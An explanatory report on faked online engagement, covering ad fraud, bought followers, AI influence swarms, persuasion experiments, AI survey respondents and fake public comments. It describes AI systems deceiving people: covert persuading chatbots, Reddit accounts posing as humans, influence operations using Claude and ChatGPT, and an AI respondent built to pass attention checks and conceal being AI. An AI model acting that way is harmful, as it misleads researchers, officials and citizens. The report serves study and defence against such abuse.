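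The Media Rating Council, an American body that sets standards for measuring audiences, divides invalid traffic into two classes. Companies can filter "general" invalid traffic, such as crawlers that identify themselves, with lists and routine checks. "Sophisticated" invalid traffic, which includes hijacked devices and bots that imitate people, takes deeper analysis to find. Traffic can be classed as invalid even if nobody intended to cheat.

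Advertisers shouldn't pay for ad views when an AI agent loads the page, because no person sees the ads, although the website still has to serve the page. Clicks are harder to judge. If an agent follows a sponsored link and buys a kettle, the advertiser has gained a customer and might gladly pay. But a fraudster could also tell a genuine shopping agent to click on hundreds of ads with no intention of buying anything. Those clicks would be fraudulent even if the agent truthfully identified the company that runs it.

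Advertisers can avoid much of this problem by paying only for completed sales. They then don't need to know whether a person or an agent clicked. Fraudsters can still use stolen cards or claim credit for sales that would have happened anyway, but both are harder than generating clicks.

### Bought stars and bought followers

GitHub doesn't pay for stars, so buyers have to profit from them in other ways. The GitHub study by He, Kapravelos and colleagues searched public records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that did almost nothing except star a project, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at around the same time. It found about six million suspected fake stars, most of which promoted short-lived malicious projects. This helps to explain why people buy stars that attract attention for less than two months. A project that steals cryptocurrency may not need longer, and the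 most direct way to reduce its earnings is to remove it quickly.

Influencers can profit from fake followers more openly, because brands may set fees by audience size. Suppose an influencer has 50,000 followers and charges $10 per thousand, or $500 a post. Another 50,000 followers would cost $700 to $1,000 at the retail prices Surfshark found for most platforms. The influencer could then charge $1,000 a post, and the extra $500 would cover the cost of the fake followers within two posts. The brand would pay twice as much to reach the same people, and an honest influencer with 60,000 real followers would look less popular than the one who bought followers. Judging influencers by their likes would help only a little, since likes are also for sale.

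Here too, paying by sale changes the incentive. If the brand gives the influencer a discount code and pays a commission each time a customer uses it, 50,000 fake followers add nothing to the influencer's earnings. The drawback is that an honest influencer gets no commission when people they persuaded buy the product in a shop without the code.

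## Do simulated crowds change what people believe?

Someone who fakes streams or ad clicks can make money even if no real person notices, but faking political support is usually pointless unless real people respond. They have to see the fake crowd, believe it is real, change their minds because of it, and then act on the new opinion. If most people drop out at any of these steps, even a huge fake crowd will have little effect.

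### The case for alarm

Schroeder and 21 colleagues set out the best-known version of the worry in *Science* in January 2026. They attribute five capabilities to malicious AI swarms: the agents can keep lasting identities, coordinate varied messages, work across several platforms, run with little human oversight, and adapt in real time to engagement, the platform and people's replies.

One operator could run thousands of personas, find out which communities are receptive, test many versions of a message and spread the ones that work. The accounts could also stay in a community long enough to slowly shift how its members talk.

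The main harm the researchers fear is a false or "synthetic" consensus. Suppose a town is arguing about a new bypass. A resident looks at the local Facebook group, a neighbourhood forum and the comments under a newspaper article, where drivers, parents and shopkeepers all seem to oppose the road. If one operator runs most of those accounts, they represent little more than one independent opinion, but the resident has no way to know that. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people are swayed more by what their peers seem to think than by evidence. The resident might turn against the bypass without having read a good argument against it.

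The article also warns of mass harassment, of people losing trust in online conversation, and, at the extreme, of governments using manufactured doubt about elections to justify emergency rule. According to the article, these harms are most likely where platforms reward engagement and don't check who is behind it, and people may limit them by moving to smaller communities or relying more on professional journalism. The article treats only narrower developments as already documented, such as persuasive AI-written text, deepfakes in several 2024 election campaigns and fabricated news outlets. It doesn't report an experiment in which a swarm changed a community's opinions.

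### Do people see the crowd?

The best-measured campaign is one that Russia ran on Twitter before the 2016 US election, using accounts that posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times and matched their answers to the posts that had appeared in their timelines.

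The researchers estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one of the campaign's posts in their timelines during the eight months before the election. Among the respondents, 1% accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. (Schroeder and colleagues describe this, slightly inaccurately, as 1% of users seeing 70% of the content.) The study's totals imply that the 15 most exposed people had more than 30,000 Russian posts each in their timelines, while the least exposed 90% had about ten each, which they may not have read.

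Other political posts also far outnumbered the Russian ones. In the last month, the average respondent's timeline had about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

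Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the campaign's posts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or votes. Their central estimate was that the campaign reduced Trump's vote by 0.18 percentage points, with a range from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. This makes a large effect unlikely, but a gain of half a point would fit the data, and Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one point each. The study also covers only one platform, and because the researchers didn't randomly assign who saw the posts, it can't firmly establish cause and effect.

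More recent evidence comes from AI companies, which can sometimes see an operation while its organisers are still preparing it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers several that used ChatGPT, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) adds two from China. Both companies rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to 6. Content that reaches mainstream media gets a 4.

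| Operation | Known size | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | Batches of 50 tweets | 1 | Anthropic |
| Chinese campaigns about US data centres and tariffs | Not stated | 1 | OpenAI |
| French advertising agency's fake newsrooms | About 70 sites, 8,913 articles and over 250 commenting accounts | 2 | Anthropic |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 accounts | 2 | Anthropic |
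| Network attacking the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 accounts | 3 | Anthropic |
| Russian "Rybar" content farm | Main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers | 3 | OpenAI |
| Articles under the name of an apparently invented scholar | 53 articles | 4 | OpenAI |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts | 4 | Anthropic |

The operations with the most fake accounts did not spread the furthest. A thousand accounts aimed at Malaysia scored 2, while a radio station and a fictitious academic whose work editors were willing to publish scored 4. Anthropic found that most of the content it examined drew little or no authentic engagement, and that the widest reach came through state media.

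OpenAI found that a Rybar user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six different accounts each posted one. The tweet with the most views got more than 150,000, on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the one with the fewest got 57, on an account with 827 followers. The same model had written both tweets, so an existing audience probably mattered much more than the writing. Another ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, recorded that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, got over 300 shares or comments.

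These reports probably understate what a capable operator can do. The companies banned some operations before they could build an audience. The companies also can't see operators who run open-weight models on their own computers, as the Chinese user said police teams were doing. The ratings describe how far content spread, so a high rating wouldn't prove that anyone believed it.

The operation closest to a full swarm, though not a clear example of one, belonged to a network aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its AI agents had long-term memory files and could keep producing content without a person directing each session. One agent read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts. But a committee of people still approved material, and Anthropic rated the operation's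 reach at only 2.

Some coordinated accounts are well placed to spread posts through a network. Di Marco and colleagues simulated how posts would spread among people who retweet one another, giving each account that received a post one chance to pass it to each of its neighbours. They compared real campaign accounts with the same number of accounts at the centre of the network. In several state-backed campaigns, posts from the campaign accounts spread at least as far as posts from the central accounts. In their data on the 2019 British election, coordinated accounts had little influence. The networks for the state-backed campaigns contained campaign accounts and people interested in similar topics, so the results don't show that the posts would reach the general public.

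### Do people take it for real?

Readers in Meng's experiment did no better than chance at telling AI-written reviews from real ones. A secret experiment on Reddit suggests that people in a live argument often don't notice anything odd either, even though they have more chances to ask questions.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum with about 3.8 million members. Users there post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and earned more than 100 deltas. According to a draft paper, their success rate was three to six times that of human users, and nobody on the forum raised concerns that AI had written the comments.

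The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and it drew widespread condemnation. The users had not agreed to take part, and the forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts pretended to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers tailored some comments to individual users by having another AI system guess each user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university's ethics committee formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment by hand for harm, and that society needs to know how well such manipulation works.

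The deception clearly worked, but the persuasion figures are harder to interpret. The people who award deltas asked to have their minds changed, and they can award one for a small concession. The human users also chose which posts to answer, so they may have faced harder cases than the AI did. Each account argued on its own, so the researchers didn't test whether people give way when ten accounts seem to agree.

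### Do apparent opinions change real ones?

Experiments on social proof come closer to testing a crowd, because they change only how popular something appears. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor ran one with about 100,000 comments on a news-sharing site (*Social Influence Bias*, 2013). They gave some new comments a fake upvote and others a fake downvote, and left the rest alone. One fake upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment, and it raised final scores by 25% on average. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them with upvotes.

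A fake upvote had a clear effect on comments about politics and business, but not on those about economics or general news. Upvotes are also a weak measure of belief, because someone may upvote a comment that others seem to like without changing their mind.

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The others joined one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. The counts made popular songs more popular, and different songs became hits in different worlds. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

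Salganik and Watts (2008) then tested false popularity in *Leading the Herd Astray* by reversing the ranking, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall, perhaps because the top-ranked songs disappointed them.

People had no opinion about these songs beforehand, and choosing a bad one wasted only a few minutes. Programmers choosing software lose more from a bad choice and can inspect the code, which may be why the experiment that altered GitHub star counts reported no effect on downloads. False popularity should therefore work best on questions people know little about, such as whether to support an unfamiliar candidate for the local council, and much less well on whether to vote for a party they have disliked for twenty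 years.

### Could a small group tip the rest?

Another set of experiments suggests that a determined minority can change a convention shared by a whole community. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues (2018) put people into online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, pairs of members saw the same picture of a face, suggested names for it and earned money if their names matched. After a group had settled on one name, the researchers added people who always insisted on another. The original members generally switched when this minority reached about 25% of the group, while smaller minorities failed to change the name.

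In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had language models play a similar game. The agents settled on shared names without central direction, and a committed minority could overturn the choice. The size of the minority needed depended on the model and on which name was already established.

Schroeder and colleagues cite both experiments when they discuss tipping points. But the game rewards players for agreeing, and one name is as good as another, so a player loses nothing by switching once enough others have. A woman who opposes a bypass because it would run past her house gains nothing by agreeing with strangers. Players must also accept whichever partner they get, whereas a forum user can ignore people, block them or leave. The experiment with language models resembles politics even less,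 because its agents had no families, friends or past votes and were instructed to earn points.

Some parts of public life do resemble the naming game. Whether a term is acceptable, or a view will be mocked, depends on what everyone else does. A swarm may therefore change what people are willing to say more easily than what they privately think.

The number of accounts needed could also be small. Suppose a forum has 100,000 members, but only 1,000 of them ever post. An operator would need to add more than 33,000 accounts to make up 25% of the membership, but only about 333 to make up 25% of the people who post. Verifying those 333 accounts at 10 cents each would cost about $33. Nobody has shown that a 25% threshold applies to political forums, but the example shows why small communities may be easier targets than whole countries.

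### One chatbot, one person

The strongest evidence on AI persuasion comes from conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for policies in text chats with British participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, compared with an unrelated chat. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also influenced behaviour in a separate test, persuading people to give Save the Children an extra 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with an extra 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

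AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human speed and length, AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

That result matters for swarms because an account that answers every comment with 300 words in under a second won't pass as human for long. To stay hidden, the agents would have to write shorter, slower replies, and so lose much of what makes AI so persuasive. Even then, each one might argue about as well as a coached champion, at almost no cost and at any time of day.

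The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity chats, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Participants in these experiments are paid to talk about a particular issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's assistant secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an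 ordinary assistant. A third group had an ordinary assistant and then, at the end, one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, with a margin of error that included zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader five-point scale of attitudes, the covert effect was 0.05 points, barely distinguishable from zero, and the open effect was 0.49 points.

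The covert arguments had a smaller effect than the open conversation partly because fewer people encountered them than expected. Velez and colleagues had expected the arguments to reach nearly everyone, but after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered one. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for all users, and 40% of the group still never saw basic income mentioned. The effect was also small among the people the arguments did reach, whom the researchers estimate moved by about 0.09 points on the five-point scale. If the assistant had reached everyone, the overall effect would have roughly doubled but still been less than a fifth of that of the open conversation.

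The comparison exaggerates the difference because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. If the 21-point effect faded as much as the effects in Hackenburg's study did, about 3 points would be left several months later.

Users of the covert assistant were also slightly more likely to think it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would presumably have lost more of them.

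Neither study tested whether people change their beliefs when they see hundreds of apparent neighbours agreeing with one another. Each participant had only one conversation partner, and may have known it was a chatbot. A crowd has less time to explain its case to each person, but it can exert a kind of social pressure that a lone chatbot can't.

### Why sceptics expect little effect

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) make much of the sceptical case in *Misinformation reloaded?* There is already far more misinformation online than anyone could read, and demand limits how much people consume, so producing more doesn't mean that they will consume more. The people who seek out false political stories usually agree with them already and had no trouble finding them before AI.

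Russia's campaign fits this argument well, since it was a small part of most people's timelines and mainly reached committed Republicans. The 50,000 Chinese posts also fit, since hardly anyone shared them. Political attitudes are hard to change, even for real campaigns with large budgets. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The minimal persuasive effects of campaign contact in general elections*, combined 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect of contacting voters was close to zero. A stranger's comment under a news story is unlikely to be more persuasive than a campaign volunteer at the door.

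People who worry about swarms can reply that these results come from campaigns without lasting, adaptive accounts. An agent that spends two years giving useful gardening advice could build up the trust and followers that most fake accounts lack, and the Rybar tweets suggest followers make a big difference. This is plausible, but the evidence so far doesn't show persuasion building up. Velez and colleagues surveyed their users every week and found no clear sign that the covert effect was growing, though eight weeks may be too short to tell.

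National averages can also hide local effects. Researchers have mainly studied national politics, where people have firm opinions and hear from many other sources. Ten fake posts in eight months won't decide a presidential election, but the same number of comments may be most of what a resident reads about a local road bypass.

A fake crowd may have an effect without persuading the public. A journalist might mistake it for public anger and write about it, and a ranking system might recommend a post because it has many likes. The operator of the Malaysian platform received a request for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account, which suggests that some customers value the numbers themselves. There is still little evidence about how often fake crowds mislead journalists or ranking systems.

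Harassment doesn't depend on persuasion either. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed that operators had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted his account, but couldn't confirm why. If the claim is true, the operation limited a critic's reach without having to change anyone's opinion of him.

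People who know that fake crowds exist may stop believing in real ones. A council, for example, could dismiss a hundred angry residents as bots. This distrust could arise even if fake crowds never persuade anyone, and exposing an operation might make it worse. Eady and colleagues caution that the reaction to Russia's campaign may have affected Americans' faith in their elections, which their study didn't measure.

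People who doubt that simulated crowds change beliefs have the better evidence on national elections and familiar issues. Their case is much weaker for small communities and for harms that don't require persuasion, because hardly anyone has measured either.

### An experiment that would settle more of the dispute

The missing experiment would test a crowd while holding its arguments constant. Researchers could build a social network, recruit people who agree to take part in a study that may involve deception, and divide them into several hundred small communities. Each community would spend six months discussing local or unfamiliar issues. The researchers would assign the communities at random to three conditions:

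- only real people
- real people and one AI account that argues for a position
- real people and many AI accounts that make the same arguments, in the same total number of posts

If opinions shifted more in the third group than in the second, the appearance of a crowd would be the likely reason. The researchers could also vary the share of AI accounts from 5% to 50% to look for a tipping point.

Researchers should ask participants privately what they think, what they believe others think, and whether they feel able to disagree. A swarm might change the second and third answers without changing the first. Participants could vote on how to spend real money, which would show whether they act on their opinions. After learning about the deception, they could say how much they trusted the genuine members. Researchers could survey them again several months later.

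Detecting a small effect would take a large study. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their main comparison, and their estimate of the covert effect had a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so reducing it to half a point would take about 73,000 people, and more if members of the same community influenced one another, as they presumably would. An effect of 5 points would be much easier to detect, and a few thousand people might be enough to rule it out.

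Asking for consent would make some participants more suspicious than ordinary users, so the experiment might underestimate what a secret swarm could do. The researchers could check this by warning some communities much more strongly than others and comparing the results.

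## Do surveys and public consultations still measure people?

Fake survey answers count directly toward the result, so they can distort it without persuading anyone. A politician or company can then act on an opinion that few real people hold.

Most online surveys use opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer questions for small payments. Some members click at random, so researchers add "attention checks", such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, *PNAS*) describes an AI respondent built to get past these checks.

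For each survey, Westwood's software invented a person with an age, race, education, income, home state and party. It sent each question to OpenAI's o4-mini along with this profile and the person's earlier answers. It then entered the reply at human speed, with realistic mouse movements and occasional typos. The software used one prompt of about 500 words for every survey.

The AI respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It also typed 17 every time on a question with instructions for humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi. Researchers also use "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for an AI system but hard for almost any person, such as reciting the US Constitution. The AI respondent declined 97.7% of these.

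### How few false answers flip a poll

Suppose a poll of 1,500 people splits 51% to 49%, or 765 to 735. If 31 AI respondents join and all back the trailing candidate, that candidate leads 766 to 765, even though the false answers make up only 2% of the enlarged sample.

Westwood did a similar calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed who was ahead, and 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. Dartmouth College, where Westwood works, put the cost at five cents an answer.

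Even without false answers, a 2-point lead in a poll isn't strong evidence of who is ahead. If voters split 51 to 49, a random sample of 1,500 honest respondents would show the wrong leader about one time in five. Random errors mostly cancel out across many polls, but an attacker's false answers all favor the same side. Adding 30 false answers to each of five out of ten such polls would move the average lead by about 1 point.

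The attacker also has to get the AI respondents into the sample. Suppose a panel has 100,000 human members, one in ten of whom answers any given invitation, and AI respondents always answer. The attacker would need about 207 accounts on the panel to get 31 of them into the poll. That is still a small number to create, unless the panel checks each member's identity.

AI respondents used only to collect survey payments can distort a poll too. With no partisan instruction, 56% of Westwood's AI respondents preferred the Democratic candidate for president in 2028 and 38% preferred the Republican. If respondents like these made up 10% of a poll and the candidates were tied among the real voters, the Democrat would appear to lead by 1.8 points.

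### How many survey respondents are AI?

The best measurements come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave the same survey to 211 people in person, to a range of AI agents, and to respondents on seven platforms. They tried 12 tests and kept the five that people rarely failed but ordinary AI agents often failed. The best one flagged suspicious pasting and typing that was too fast or too even. Two others relied on instructions in transparent text, which an agent reads but a person can't see.

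| Respondents | Failed at least one test | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% | – |
| Prolific | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 9% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% | 18% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) | 41.0% | 40% |

The last column corrects for false alarms by assuming that the tests catch every AI agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people. The corrected estimates may still be too high, because people at home can paste text or look up answers more easily than people sitting with a research assistant. If 6% of honest people at home failed a test, the estimate for Prolific would be zero. The samples were also small, with 76 to 205 respondents per platform.

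A study funded by Prolific found much less AI use in surveys. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Andrew Gordon, the lead author and a Prolific employee, suspects that scripted bots rather than chatbots produced the flagged answers, because those answers were poor and chatbots did better than people on nearly every measure.

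Prolific has a financial interest in this result and has not let outsiders examine the detector. The detector made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people, but a sample that small can't rule out that it misses about 2% of AI responses or wrongly flags about 2% of human ones. The study also used respondents with high approval ratings, which may explain some of the difference from Zhang's figures. MTurk was by far the worst in both studies, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

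Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood never tested whether an AI respondent could join a managed panel, build up a credible history and keep taking part unnoticed. They also complain that he withheld his code. Gordon is a co-author, Rothschild used to advise Prolific, and *PNAS* rejected the reply. The objection about panels is still a good one, because a successful attacker has to do more than pass a survey's questions.

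Rothschild and colleagues also distinguish AI agents from people who use a chatbot for some of their answers. The second group may be much larger. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. These respondents are real people and may hold the opinions they submit, but the chatbot can change what they appear to think. Stanford Graduate School of Business warns that AI-written answers to a workplace survey could make prejudice seem to have disappeared, because chatbots write only positive things about groups that face discrimination.

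### Which safeguards work?

Checking the text of answers is the weakest approach. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against agents that kept up a persona throughout a survey. Combining signs from the respondent's behaviour worked better.

Asking people not to use AI has given mixed results. The Stanford researchers say it can reduce AI use, while *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that explicit instructions made relatively little difference. In the same experiments, AI agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. Westwood's agent shows that a prompt can stop an agent from disclosing that it is AI.

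Zhang's tests caught every agent whose designer didn't know the tests. An expert who knew all of them and could practise on the survey built an agent that was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey. Zhang and colleagues point out that nobody could earn money using it on a survey that pays $1. But a political attacker doesn't need to earn money, and 31 responses would cost only $193. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often is therefore an important part of the defence.

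Identity checks limit how many accounts one person can open, but a verified member can still hand the survey to an AI agent or sell the account. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Facebook posts in which people traded MTurk worker IDs. Proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to one real person, has the same weakness.

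Address-based recruitment makes it much harder to get AI agents into a survey. The survey company picks home addresses at random and mails invitations to them, so nobody can volunteer or sign up a thousand agents. Westwood thinks such surveys are probably immune to the attack, though a person who receives an invitation could still let a chatbot answer.

In an opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked the same question of its own panel, which is recruited at random by post, 3% of that age group agreed (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 2024). Careless or dishonest people could have produced this gap without any AI. Random recruitment helps against both these respondents and AI agents, but it costs more and takes longer, so opt-in surveys will probably remain common.

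### Replacing respondents openly

Some researchers and companies use synthetic respondents on purpose. Simulating a few hundred people chosen to match the population takes minutes and costs very little, so a company can test 50 slogans on them before paying real people to judge the best three.

Some tests of synthetic survey respondents have gone well. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey participants and had it predict their votes in three presidential elections. The predictions correlated with the real votes at 0.90 to 0.94. But the backgrounds included party and ideology, which already predict most Americans' votes, so a pollster who has asked people about those has already done much of the survey.

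In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to an AI agent. The agents predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80% of their answers, the agent gets about 68% right. This is impressive, but the method required a long interview with every person simulated.

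Profiles containing only demographic facts work less well. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes earlier research in which telling models to answer like a member of a group only modestly improved the match with that group. The paper's own profiles also include attitudes and moral views, and it argues that demographic facts alone often can't capture the complexity of human opinion.

Synthetic respondents also tend to vary too little. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer as various Americans and rate social groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings were close to those in a real survey, but the individual ratings varied less. If real ratings had a standard deviation of 25 and simulated ones 15, a researcher who used the simulation to plan a real survey would recruit only about a third of the people needed, because the required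 number depends on the square of the standard deviation.

The relationships between answers can also be wrong. Bisbee and colleagues estimated how characteristics such as age and party were related to the ratings. Nearly half of these estimates differed significantly from those in the real survey, and about a third of those that differed pointed in the opposite direction. Results also changed when the researchers reworded the prompt or used the same prompt a few months later. In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) compared GPT's answers to a personality questionnaire with those of 111 Italian students. They argue that plausible scores aren't enough, because the answers also have to vary and fit together as people's do.

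Small groups are especially hard to simulate. Models are trained on less text written by their members, and a survey may include too few of them to reveal a model's mistakes. Tigre and Souto's warning about reversed patterns among subgroups applies here.

Newer models may do better than the ones in these tests, but adding more simulated people won't fix a model's biases. Ten thousand answers would appear to have a margin of error of about 1 point, even if the model were wrong by 10 points. The method is safest for finding confusing questions or narrowing down ideas that real people will judge later. It is riskiest for new issues and for groups that a company knows little about, which are often why companies do surveys.

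### Comments on the public record

People could fake millions of public comments without language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted about 8.5 million supporting repeal, mostly using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million opposing it, under invented names.

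Many of the net neutrality comments repeated the same text or swapped phrases in and out of a template, which made them easier to identify. Language models remove that clue because they can word each comment differently. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 7,000 US state legislators about 32,000 emails on six issues, some written by GPT-3 and the others by people. Their article *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation* (2023) reports that legislators' offices answered 15.4% of the AI-written emails and 17.3% of the human ones.

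Kreps and Kriner found no significant difference in reply rates between emails written by GPT-3 and by people on three of the issues they tested. A reply shows only that an office thought the email was worth answering, and some offices answer almost everything. GPT-3 was far weaker than today's models, so any disadvantage from AI writing has probably shrunk since then.

### What happened in southern California?

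In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for about 17 million people, voted 7–5 against rules to phase down gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, which advertised itself as an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Government Technology republished the Los Angeles Times investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

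That headline goes further than the evidence. The article says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive later denied using AI in this campaign, and Planning Magazine reports that the agency never definitively concluded that AI had written the comments. Even so, the lawmaker who wrote a California bill still described them as "generated by AI" in a June 2026 legislative analysis.

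There is better evidence that some people hadn't agreed to send the emails. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the emails. One email thanked the head of the agency for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. But five replies are too few to reliably estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were sent without consent. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of people who hadn't agreed could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, so it would have needed only 4% of them to agree.

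The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said the platform "made the ultimate difference", though he had an interest in making the campaign look successful. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. The result would have flipped if two members had switched sides, but nobody has shown what decided any member's vote.

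### Impersonated, invented or assisted

Impersonation, invented people and AI-assisted writing are different problems. An impersonator uses a real person's name and may put them on record as holding a view they reject. An agency can catch this by asking the person. Emailing a confirmation link before accepting a comment would help, unless the impersonator supplies their own email address. When the person is invented, nobody can complain that their name was misused, so the agency needs some evidence that the sender exists.

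Someone who uses AI to write their own comment isn't faking engagement. In Britain, a service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds to object and drafts letters for neighbours. Its founders built it after spending hundreds of hours opposing a development near their home. A developer can pay a lawyer to do the same work, so the tool may make consultations fairer, though it also gives officials much more to read.

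Under SB 1159, a 2026 California law, AI systems don't count as a "person" or "member of the public" in several statutes on public participation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) proposed amendments to protect people who use AI for their own comments and to ban false claims that a real person had taken part. The Assembly passed the bill 74–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and the governor approved it on 30 September.

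The definition alone wouldn't have stopped the emails in southern California, which all appeared to come from people. The bill also lets agencies use detection tools that AI companies must provide under another state law. According to the committee's analysis, that law covers images, audio and video, so the tools may not help much with written comments.

A case in New Mexico shows how hard it can be to tell real comments from fake ones, even when there is no finding that AI was involved. The state's attorney general examined 17,419 comments on an air permit for Project Jupiter, a data center for Oracle and OpenAI. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, reports that between 10,000 and 10,600 were the same supportive form letter, sent from about 9,000 internet addresses. About 4,700 others, mostly opposed, came from 17 addresses. Another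 22 carried the names of officials and organisations but came from one computer.

Some residents said that after canvassers approached them, their names appeared on supportive letters without their permission. Oracle acknowledged allegations about "a small number" of submissions and said that the project's website had passed on every comment, including hundreds of opposing ones. Counting internet addresses can't settle who is right, because letters that people never approved can come from thousands of addresses, and a campaign group could forward thousands of genuine letters from one office. The attorney general said that his findings didn't establish who was responsible for any particular comment or what they had intended.

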